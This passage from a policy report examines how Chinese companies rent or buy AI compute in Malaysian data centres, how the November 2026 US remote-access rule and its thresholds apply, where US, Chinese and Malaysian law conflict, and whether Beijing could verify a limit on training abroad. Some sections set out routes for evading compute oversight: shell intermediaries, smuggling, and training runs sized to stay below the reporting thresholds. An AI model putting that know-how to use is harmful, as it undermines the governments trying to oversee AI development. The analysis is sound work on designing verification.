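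Beijing could try to use an offer Malaysia has already made. In June 2025, MITI said it would cooperate with "any government" that needed help monitoring trade in sensitive goods under that government's export controls. The ministry was responding to American concerns, but the wording would also cover China. If Beijing put Chinese networking equipment for AI clusters under export control, for example, it could ask Malaysia to check where a shipment had gone. The offer is about trade in goods, so it doesn't clearly cover questions about who uses Nvidia's chips.

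Malaysia could also let Chinese officials inspect a site, much as Singaporean officers accompanied the American agents to Megaspeed. But those agents were checking American chips under American rules, and China would have to explain why it wanted to count such chips in a Malaysian building. Malaysia would have little reason to agree while it is trying to convince Washington that it isn't helping China get around the restrictions.

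Beijing can find out which chips a Chinese company uses abroad more easily through the company than through the host country's records. A company that owns its data center can send employees to count the machines and report the result to officials at home. If it rents servers, it may not need to send anyone, because an engineer with full control of a server can usually read the chips' serial numbers from China using Nvidia's standard software. Chinese officials who already know which company to ask could therefore get much of the information the host has. Malaysian records would mainly help them check whether the company was telling the truth.

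### The four arrangements under Malaysian rules

None of the four arrangements needs a permit under the 2025 directive as long as the chips stay in Malaysia. They differ in how much the government learns about the company behind the training.

| Arrangement | What Malaysia usually learns | What it may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Owned centre | The Chinese owner, the site and its power use | Whether the center trains models |
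| Leased capacity | The foreign operator, the site and its power use | The Chinese customer |
| Intermediary | The landlord, and the intermediary as its tenant | The customer behind the intermediary |
| Short rental | Nothing beyond what it knows about the existing center | The renter, and what its engineers came to do |

Malaysia has the most power over data centres that Chinese companies own. Alibaba, for example, needs planning permission and electricity for each new site in Johor, and must deal with officials under its own name or that of a known subsidiary. Malaysia could try to attach conditions on AI training to the tax breaks it offers.

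When a Chinese company leases computing capacity abroad, the foreign operator deals with the host country's officials. Aolani could truthfully describe itself as a Singapore company building an AI cloud in Malaysia, without mentioning ByteDance. Under the proposed law, Malaysia would learn how many chips were arriving, and an official who saw 36,000 might ask who they were for.

Speedmatrix illustrates how much the records reveal about an intermediary. MITI knew about the company and its chips, and officials had visited data centers where it was a tenant, but its link to Alibaba became public through journalists and internal company records. Malaysia can now send landlords a notice naming Speedmatrix and asking them to stop serving it. However, a new company with different directors could take over the same role, and the notice wouldn't cover it until someone made the connection.

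The developer in the suitcase case would still attract little attention. Its 300 servers were already in a working data center, so it needed no planning permission or new power supply. The chip directive doesn't cover hard drives full of training data, and the corporate registry would show a local company with Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

### Investment and Chinese demand

Malaysia has a large financial stake in data centers. Mustaffa reports that it approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data center and cloud investments in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2 percent of all the investment it approved. In 2021 the figure for data centers was 1.25 billion ringgit, or 0.4 percent. The total since 2021 is nearly $100 billion.

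People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. This is an estimate, since data centers don't have to report who uses them. Half would be 700 megawatts, and the 114 megawatts that Speedmatrix leased from YTL and DayOne would be about a sixth of that.

If all 700 megawatts went to Blackwell chips, which use roughly 2 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment, Malaysia could run about 350,000 of them, or 875,000 H100-equivalents. The real number must be much lower, because Malaysian data centers also run social media and online shopping services. Even so, Malaysia could account for a large share of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies are thought to use abroad.

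These figures explain why Malaysia was slow to ask about tenants. A requirement to name every customer might have sent Chinese companies to Indonesia or Thailand. Malaysian officials also object in principle to enforcing another country's controls. In November, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim described Malaysia as a trading nation that welcomes investment.

But Malaysia needs the United States more than it needs any one group of customers. The chips are American, and the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit of approved projects across all industries. China and Singapore followed with about 38 billion ringgit each. In July 2025, MITI warned companies that they could face secondary sanctions, penalties for doing business with a company that Washington has targeted.

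In November 2026, American suspicion cost YTL Power an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, within days. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new data centers had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could now struggle to raise money. The former project manager thought that up to half of the capacity companies had signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built.

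## American licensing and conflicts between the three legal systems

The US Commerce Department issued the rule that unsettled Malaysia's bankers. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed an American licence to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. A data center in Johor with a Chinese customer now has to deal with American, Malaysian and Chinese law.

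### How American law reaches a chip in Johor

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to American products wherever they are and to many foreign products made with American technology or equipment. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, and a chip shipped from there to Malaysia can need an American licence even if it never enters the United States.

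The regulations also cover chips after their first shipment. Sending a chip from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and changing its user or use within the same country is an "in-country transfer". BIS can require a licence for either.

Beijing has authority over training in Johor because the company and its people are Chinese, while Washington's authority comes from the American technology in the chips. In 1982, when Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, the European Community rejected the idea that a country's authority follows its technology abroad, arguing that goods and technology have no nationality.

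Until November, BIS treated buying chips very differently from renting them. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, has needed a licence to receive advanced chips in any country. BIS confirmed this in guidance on May 31, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) point out that the guidance did not require legitimate data centers to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

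The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says renting was outside the rules because BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power through the cloud was not an export. The new rule narrows that exception. Owners may also face questions about past contracts, because the rule makes claims about the legal status of earlier Chinese rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls those claims "significant but contestable".

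### The November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on November 15, filed the text the next day and published it on November 19, when it took effect. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the agency collects comments until January 19, 2027. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

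*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), creates two licence requirements. Under the first, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data center in any country will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS reviews applications case by case.

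Under American export law, a company "knows" a fact if it is aware that the fact is highly probable, and it can't protect itself by deliberately not asking. Sellers and data centers must therefore investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers.

The rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so renting through a Singapore subsidiary or incorporating the parent in the Cayman Islands doesn't by itself avoid it. A company that has actually moved its headquarters out of China might avoid it. The AI company Manus could count as a Singapore company under the American rule, even though Beijing still treated it as Chinese after it moved to Singapore.

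The rule also covers data centers whose chips arrived before November. If one later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand but a weaker one to an owner whose data center is already full and who has a seven-year contract.

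The second requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed, according to Stan. This exemption doesn't extend to the first requirement, so an American cloud company could bring chips to Johor without a licence under the second requirement but would need one to rent a large cluster to Alibaba. Some shipments that were on their way on November 19 can arrive without a new licence until December 21.

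Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see, are exempt from the data center requirement. That could matter a lot to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on such a system. But the same chips can train a language model, so an owner that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

Malaysia's chip directive uses the same measure, peak speed multiplied by the number of bits, which comes to about 15,800 for an H100. A total of 12 million is therefore about 760 H100s.

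Many chips support several number formats, and a chip's TPP is the highest value calculated for any of them. This makes a large difference for Nvidia's GB300, which is especially fast with four-bit numbers.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
| H100 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,800 | About 760 |
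| B200 | 2,250 at 16 bits | 36,000 | About 330 |
| GB300 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 |

Three GB300 racks, with 72 chips each, are already over the limit. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian intermediary that ran chips for Alibaba, ordered 249.

Huang and Lin, who reported the suitcase case, say only that the chips were advanced Nvidia models. If the assumed 2,400 chips were H100s, their total would be about 38 million TPP, more than three times the threshold, and the data center would now need a licence. If they were older A100s, the total would be 11.98 million TPP, just below the threshold.

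Customers can't avoid the threshold by dividing a training run among several buildings. Morrison Foerster says the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, which share work and data over a network. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Since the rule refers to companies in the plural, the threshold appears to cover all of a data center's Chinese customers together. If so, four Chinese developers renting 200 H100s each in the same data center would exceed it.

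A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40 percent of its rated speed could perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in a month. It would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold at which China's draft export controls would restrict a model. The American limit is therefore far stricter, although it applies to the number of chips a customer can use, while the Chinese limit applies to the number of operations used to train a model.

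### Megaspeed and Alibaba

On November 24, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List. Sellers need a licence to send them anything covered by American export rules. Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International are listed under Malaysia, and the others under Singapore and Thailand. According to Mustaffa, American officials saw a "significant risk" that the three listed under Malaysia were involved in diverting advanced hardware to unauthorized users or uses.

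The listing makes the chips that Speedmatrix already has in Johor harder to replace or add to, but it doesn't stop them from running. Neither the listing nor Malaysia's notice to data centers would cover a new company that took over Speedmatrix's role. The remote-access rule closes part of that gap, because it applies to any chip owner that knows its customer's parent is in China.

Alibaba, whose subsidiary Apex is also on the list, said on November 19 that it was still assessing how the new rules could affect its data center plans abroad. It did not mention any training run. Chan reports that the company had spent 50.5 billion yuan (about $7.6 billion) on capital investment in the previous quarter, 60 percent more than a year earlier.

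Tencent's president, Martin Lau, was more direct, telling investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of the company's next models. He said companies would have less advanced computing power no matter when they had started leasing or building abroad.

### One cluster and three governments

The 4,300 B200 chips in the earlier example belong to a Malaysian company, which keeps them in Johor and rents them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou developer for four years, for $300 million in total. Together the chips have about 155 million TPP, 13 times the American threshold.

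| Government | Who reports to it | What it learns | Is the developer named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The chip seller and the Malaysian owner, in licence applications | The chips, their location, the user and the purpose | Yes |
| Malaysia | The Malaysian owner | The project, site and power supply, and under a planned law the number of imported chips | Usually not |
| China | The parent in Hangzhou | Money sent to the subsidiary, and any exports of listed technology or protected data | Yes, but perhaps without the cluster |

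Only the American licence application has to link the developer to the chips. To complete it, the Malaysian owner has to ask its tenant who controls the company and what it plans to run. BIS can also attach conditions to a licence, such as a requirement to keep records of how the tenant uses the machines. If BIS approved the lease, the US government could therefore know more about this training run than the Chinese government does.

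The American rule creates lease paperwork that China's investment rules probably don't require, and part of it will be in offices in Hangzhou. Beijing could obtain much of this information by asking the developer for a copy of what it gave the owner.

### Where the laws conflict

The first conflict arises when the Malaysian owner asks the Chinese company for information, because China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without approval. BIS has criminal investigators as well as licensing officers, so a cautious Chinese company would treat it as a law-enforcement body. Sending the documents through the Malaysian owner might not avoid the restriction if everyone knows they are going to BIS.

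Whether the ban applies depends largely on where the information is stored. It doesn't apply to logs that exist only on the servers in Johor, but it does apply to a copy of them in Hangzhou. The Malaysian owner can also tell BIS what it has seen in its own building. Details about the parent's shareholders, research plans or earlier models are harder to obtain without records from China.

A company that breaks this ban can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or 5 million yuan (about $700,000) if the consequences are serious. It can also ask Chinese officials for approval, but they would then learn about the lease and could delay the licence by not answering before February 17.

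The second conflict arises if the owner obeys Washington and ends the lease. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign country's discriminatory measures against Chinese companies, and it lets those companies sue for damages in Chinese courts. In May 2025 MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, warned that anyone who helped enforce American guidance against the use of Huawei's AI chips could be breaking Chinese law. The Hangzhou developer could argue that the owner had likewise helped enforce American policy by ending the lease.

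MOFCOM's blocking rules, also from 2021, fit this case closely. They cover foreign laws that unjustifiably stop a Chinese company from doing normal business with a company in a third country, and Beijing would describe the lease in Johor as normal business of this kind. The ministry can forbid compliance with such a law, and the Chinese company can apply for an exemption from the order.

These rules also require a Chinese company to tell MOFCOM within 30 days if a foreign law restricts its business in this way, which could help Beijing learn about training abroad. If the Hangzhou parent lost its servers because of the November rule, it might have to report a lease it never had to file as an investment. It is less clear whether the duty applies if only the Singapore subsidiary signed the contract, because that subsidiary is not legally a Chinese company.

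China has also used its April 2026 regulations on improper extraterritorial jurisdiction in a case involving the online retailer JD.com. It could clearly use them against an American rule on what a Malaysian company may rent to a Chinese one.

For the Malaysian owner, the American threat is still much greater than the Chinese one. Washington can impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, prosecute serious violations and cut off the supply of chips. A Chinese court can do little to an owner that has no assets in China. A company with interests on both sides is in a more difficult position. One example is DayOne, which is partly Chinese-owned and is ending its contract with Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix is Malaysian, so a claim under Chinese law would have to come from the Chinese customer behind it, and that customer would first have to admit its involvement.

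Malaysia's advice to follow the American restrictions isn't binding, and no Malaysian law forbids following them. The owner's problem in Malaysia is more likely to be the lease. Common-law courts generally excuse a company from a contractual duty that is illegal where it must be performed, but renting out the chips is still legal in Johor. Unless the lease has a clause about American export rules, the owner might have to pay damages for ending it early.

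### Beijing's response

On November 17, two days before the rule took effect, MOFCOM warned of countermeasures if Washington acted alone on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Chan reports that Beijing has also called the rule "economic coercion".

China's blocking laws would do little to restore the lost computing. MOFCOM can forbid a Chinese company to comply with the American rule, but the servers' owner decides whether to keep them running, and that owner may be a Malaysian or Singaporean company that Beijing can't give orders to. Beijing would do better to put pressure on owners with business in China, or to retaliate against American interests in another area of trade.

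The rule also gives the Chinese government a reason not to fight it too hard, since it makes Chinese developers more dependent on Chinese chips, which officials in Beijing have been asking for since 2025.

In the rule, Washington also warns host countries that tolerating evasion could lead to import restrictions, stricter export licensing or the blacklisting of foreign companies involved. A Malaysian official who received a Chinese request to protect a lease would have to weigh the request against the risk of these penalties.

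### Will training go home?

The rule may reduce Beijing's problem by sending large training runs back to China, where officials have full authority over the building, the staff and the electricity. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarizes a similar prediction by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them for customers abroad. The firm has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared.

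The division of work makes sense under the new threshold. A company can serve customers from many separate clusters with fewer than 760 H100s each, while a large training run needs thousands of chips working closely together. The rule doesn't exempt serving customers, but that work is easier to keep under the limit.

But China may not have enough chips to take over the training. Based on the Institute for Progress's forecast for the end of 2026, Chinese companies would have about 3.6 million H100-equivalents left if they lost all their remote chips, and would need about 28 percent more to make up the loss. Nvidia has also stopped shipping the H200, one of the few strong chips that Chinese companies could legally buy. Lau expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run but to face delays in the meantime. For the next year or so, some of the training that leaves Malaysia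 will probably not happen at all.

It will not all leave at once, either. A cluster the size of the one planned for ByteDance in Malaysia could finish two training runs of 10^26 FLOP within the 90 days. The rule removes an unused American control on model weights, and a developer could take the finished models home.

### Or out of sight?

The opposite prediction is that Chinese companies will turn to more shell companies, smaller data centers and smuggled chips to hide what they are doing from both Washington and Beijing. The developer in the suitcase case did something similar, switching to a new Malaysian company when checks on customers became stricter. The black market was also active before the new rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the price of a rack with Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million.

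Large clusters are hard to hide in this way. The chips planned for ByteDance would need about 70 megawatts, including cooling, and the project would have to involve a supplier, a bank and a power company. Each now has more reason to ask about the customer. Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

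An arrangement that deceives Washington may not deceive Beijing. The developer's managers and engineers know where they are training, and they have little reason to fear punishment in China for breaking an American rule that Beijing condemns. Chinese officials would still have to ask the right company, and additional shell companies would make that company harder to identify from documents alone.

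Smuggling can put the hardware within Beijing's direct reach. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be some 750,000 chips. American officials may not know where the chips are, but Chinese inspectors could visit those in mainland data centers.

Each prediction is more convincing for a different kind of customer. The largest developers need clusters that are hard to conceal, so the rule will probably push them toward licenses, Chinese chips or smaller plans. Some may build their own data centers abroad with Chinese hardware, in which case Beijing would have only investment filings and perhaps technology export records to rely on. Small developers can avoid detection more easily.

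A Chinese developer may be able to train a model abroad without breaking any law. It could rent 750 H100s in Johor for a month at about $2 per chip per hour, or roughly $1.1 million. This would fall below the American threshold as long as the data center had no other large Chinese customers. If the developer used public text and open-source software, it would probably have nothing to report in China, and Malaysia doesn't ask data centers to name their customers. In that month, the developer could train a model with about 13 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens without any of the three governments receiving a report.

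## Whether Beijing could enforce a limit on training abroad

China's rules restrict what a company may send abroad, but not the size of the model it trains there. Suppose Beijing promised, perhaps in an agreement with Washington, to require Chinese companies to get its permission before using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, wherever the chips are. That threshold is a tenth of the figure in China's draft export controls. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, two of which would require a licence above the same threshold.

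The argument that Beijing could keep this promise abroad has five premises:

1. It would learn of a run above the limit in time to act.
2. It could tie the run to a Chinese parent company.
3. It could order the parent to stop.
4. It could check that the parent had obeyed.
5. It would want to do all this.

The argument works only if all five conditions hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding in a given case, and they were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But they aren't independent, because a government that badly wanted to enforce a limit could write rules that made training runs easier to find. Beijing would also only need to find runs by companies that disobeyed it.

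### Chips outside the agreement

Most research on verifying AI agreements is about how one state could check another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into confirming that companies use known chips as they have declared and making sure nobody is using chips that inspectors don't know about. Offshore compute complicates both tasks because the company and the chips are in different countries.

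In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require official monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. They write that a halt has to cover every country. They expect nearly all states to join, some because they come to share the concern about superintelligence and others to gain benefits or avoid sanctions.

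Under the draft, each member would declare the chips within its jurisdiction. If Malaysia joined, it would declare a cluster in Johor that a Chinese company rents. If Malaysia didn't join, China might have to answer for the cluster, even though it has authority only over the company and not over the machines or the building. The word "jurisdiction" leaves unclear whether a member must also declare chips that its companies only rent.

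According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Scher and colleagues' draft is also the only one of the eight proposals that would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. That rule seems designed to stop outsiders from renting members' chips. If China joined, Beijing would face the reverse problem of Chinese companies renting chips in countries that may not have joined. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would keep the most advanced chips away from countries that don't take part, but Malaysia already has many of them.

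*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that American export controls depend on someone being able to check how buyers use chips, notice when chips are diverted through third countries, and keep restricted companies off cloud services. The controls provide none of these abilities. A Chinese limit on training abroad would depend on much the same abilities.

Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out legal and commercial obstacles and questions of sovereignty, which may well matter more in Johor than technical obstacles.

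### Would Beijing learn of the run?

Large clusters are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A center of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would use about 70 megawatts. Beijing can also question the developer's engineers, many of whom work in China.

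A satellite image of a data center doesn't show when a training run starts inside it. A run on the 36,000 B200 chips planned for ByteDance would pass 10^25 FLOP in three to four days. Officials who learned about the run from a newspaper a month later would be too late to keep it below that level.

When companies hide information from Washington, they also make a limit on training abroad harder for Beijing to enforce. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that Chinese owners may have released less information about their machines to avoid American scrutiny, especially if they used smuggled chips. If a company leaves its foreign clusters out of its documents for this reason, Beijing also has fewer records to check.

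Beijing would therefore probably know about the largest clusters, but it would often miss the start of a particular training run. It might not know about clusters below 10 megawatts at all. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure is based on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### Whose run is it?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But when a Chinese company rents chips, this method identifies only their owner, not the Chinese company using them.

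Beijing could instead start by writing to every Chinese developer capable of training such a model. It already knows many of them from their applications to offer chatbots in China, and most would find the letter difficult to ignore.

The list would have gaps. At $2 per chip per hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A start-up that serves only foreign customers may never have applied for chatbot approval in China. If it buys computing power through an intermediary, as Alibaba did through Megaspeed, officials who find the cluster will see only the intermediary's name.

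### Could Beijing stop it?

Once officials identify the right parent company, they can probably stop the training run. ByteDance and Manus's owners reportedly obeyed more burdensome orders, which makes this the best supported of the five premises.

The main difficulty is deciding which companies the promise covers. Beijing treated Manus as Chinese after the company moved to Singapore because Beijing wanted to block its sale. If Washington later complained about a large training run by a similar company, Beijing would have an incentive to call that company Singaporean. An agreement would need a definition of a Chinese company that both governments had to use in both situations.

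### Could Beijing check?

Officials could begin with the developer's records. Training software normally logs how much data a model has processed, which lets an inspector estimate the training FLOP. The inspector can also rerun a short stretch of training from one saved checkpoint and see whether the result matches the next saved checkpoint.

Another check, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, compares the amount of computation a company declares with the amount its chips could have done. Suppose a developer has leased 36,000 B200s for five weeks and reports one training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the limit. That run would take the cluster only about three days, so an inspector would ask what the chips did for the rest of the five weeks.

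A Chinese developer could say its chips abroad were answering customers' questions rather than training a model. To test that claim, Chinese inspectors would want measurements such as the traffic between the chips and the chips' power use, but the inspectors have no right to enter the building where the chips are. The developer's records in Hangzhou may be accurate, but the developer can choose which ones to keep there.

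A company could also split up the work by training a model to just below the limit, calling it finished, and then starting a "new" run from the same weights. To prevent this, the promise would have to cover all the training a model has received, including training done in China. Scher and colleagues' draft addresses this with a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models.

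Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify what companies do with AI chips. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that record the traffic between them, and sensors that measure things like power. Engineers have yet to build or test much of this equipment. The other three, whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work, rely on people. Governments could start these with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

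Beijing has an advantage in investigating its own companies because it can interview their staff. Interviews would help Washington much less, since a Chinese engineer might report a hidden training run to Chinese officials but hesitate to tell a foreign government. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. Washington is unlikely to accept Beijing's assurance that a company had obeyed the limit.

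### Would Beijing want to?

Chinese officials speak publicly about the risk of losing control of AI. When China proposed new export controls in October, MOFCOM's spokesperson said China wanted AI to remain under human control and was willing to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control. President Xi Jinping made a similar point to President Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

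The spokesperson's main example was software that writes and alters malicious code by itself, which could be dangerous if terrorists or other hostile groups obtained it. This danger is a reason to control who gets a technology, but it supports a limit on training only if officials also believe larger models are more dangerous wherever companies train them. The draft uses training compute to decide which models to restrict, so officials seem to accept at least part of that reasoning.

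Competition gives Beijing a reason not to limit training abroad. Such training lets Chinese developers use chips they can't get at home, and the October draft would make it easier for them to send technology to their own foreign computing centers. The same danger can prompt both caution and competition. AsiaOne reported that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model worried Beijing and also led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

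Officials may have other reasons not to look too closely at training abroad. If a complete list of foreign clusters leaked, Washington could use it to cut off the suppliers. And if Beijing has no such list, it can't be accused of ignoring one. But the gaps in its current rules aren't good evidence that officials left them deliberately. The definition of investment that probably leaves out server leases dates from 2017, years before this kind of training became common.

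A limit would also have some attractions for Beijing. If it applied only to training abroad, it would push developers toward Chinese chips. If it bound American companies too, it would hold back the leaders in the field, who have more computing power to give up.

Whether Beijing would enforce a limit depends heavily on what the United States does. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they can't trust their rivals to do the same. If China alone promised to limit training, it would have little reason to look hard for violations. A shared limit that Washington visibly kept would give it a better reason, although it would also increase the advantage a Chinese company could gain from a secret training run.

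### Two training runs

In the first example, a large Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary leases 36,000 B200s in Johor and trains a model on them for five weeks. The run uses about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the limit.

In the second, smaller example, a start-up in Hangzhou pays a Malaysian intermediary to use 4,000 H200s, which have about the same arithmetic speed as H100s. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips perform about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 12 weeks. At $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $16 million.

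| Premise | 36,000 leased B200s, five weeks | 4,000 H200s through an intermediary, 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of the run in time | Probably knows the cluster, but the run passes the limit within four days | Unlikely without a tip, though it would have about ten weeks to act on one |
| Ties it to a parent | Yes | Probably not |
| Can order the parent to stop | Yes | Yes, if it knows which company to call |
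| Can check | Partly, through staff and records in China | Partly, with fewer people to ask |
| Wants to | Doubtful, because the model could matter to China's position in AI | More likely, since less is at stake |

Under current rules, the large run would escape the limit because the first premise fails. Beijing could find out about the lease and knows the developer well, but nobody has to tell it when training begins. If the developer had to ask permission in advance, the last premise would be the weakest. Officials might grant permission, which would technically keep the promise, or accept a doubtful explanation of what the chips were doing.

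The second premise would fail for the smaller run. Its chips would use about 4 megawatts, too little to detect reliably by satellite, and they might be in a much larger building full of other customers' machines. Even if an American official told Beijing that someone was using these chips to train a large model, Chinese officials would still have to find out who the intermediary's customer was. They couldn't force the intermediary to tell them, and the customer might not appear in Malaysia's records.

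The size of the clusters Beijing would have to monitor depends on the limit. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the smaller cluster would need about two years to exceed it, so Beijing could safely ignore that cluster. At the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, the same cluster would need only a week, and Beijing would have to monitor clusters of hundreds of chips instead of only those with thousands. Koopmanschap and Barten expect limits to fall over time because better methods let developers achieve the same results with less computing.

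### Reports from parents, hosts and sellers

The simplest remedy is to require Chinese parent companies to report the foreign clusters their groups use, which Beijing could do without anyone else's consent. The requirement would have to cover leases and computing bought through intermediaries, and companies would have to report the number and type of chips, the site, the owner and the dates. They would also have to give notice before starting a large training run.

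A cluster of about 800 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is very close to the size at which a data center now needs an American licence to serve Chinese customers. Beijing could therefore set its reporting threshold at the same level and ask for much of the information those customers must already give the chips' owner.

This reporting duty would close most of the gap for the large run. It would help less with the smaller run, because a start-up that hides behind an intermediary may also file a false report. Officials would need a second source to check the parent's report against.

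Host states could help Beijing enforce a limit. Malaysia, for example, could start requiring data centers to name their customers, but it would have little reason to do so for Beijing while Washington is pressing it over Chinese access to chips. A request from both governments under a joint agreement would be easier to accept. Scher and colleagues propose making countries like Malaysia members of an agreement, with duties of their own.

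Chip sellers are a second possible source. Making advanced chips takes equipment and parts that only a few companies supply, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to track every new chip from the factory to a data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a shared export list under which members would in effect need a licence from an international authority to sell AI chips to certain countries. The authority could require sellers to declare who will use the chips. But a seller may know only the first buyer, and its declaration goes out of date when that buyer finds a new customer.

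*Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes that large computing providers tell the US government about their biggest data centers and about large jobs that customers run on them. Reports about customers' jobs would be more useful for monitoring Chinese training abroad because they can identify the customer. But the reports would go to Washington, so Beijing would see them only if the two governments shared such information. The United States might have to tell China which Chinese company was violating the limit China had agreed to.

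Joint inspection would give the best evidence of what the chips were doing. Inspectors from both countries could count the machines, look at the logs and rerun part of the training. They would need permission from Malaysia and the owner, and the developer would worry about American inspectors seeing its model. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the monitoring devices and analyze the data on small, secured clusters, so that inspectors could check a claim without taking a company's secrets. That technology isn't ready, so inspections would make the most sense at a few of the largest sites.

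The most practical combination is a report from the Chinese parent company and a separate one from the company that rents out the chips. If the two reports described different clusters, officials would know where to start investigating. To hide a run, the customer and the provider would both have to lie, and the provider would risk losing its supply of American chips. This would work better for the smaller run than satellites or host-country electricity data, but it would still fail if the provider didn't know who was behind its customer.

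### The US–China dialogue

None of these measures is known to be under negotiation. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. That exclusion would make it difficult to raise questions about Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips abroad.

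Xi and Trump approved the idea during Xi's state visit later that week. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. In the official statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither statement mentions a limit on training.

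The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. It also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Washington's competitive interests, like Beijing's, evidently stand in the way of a limit.

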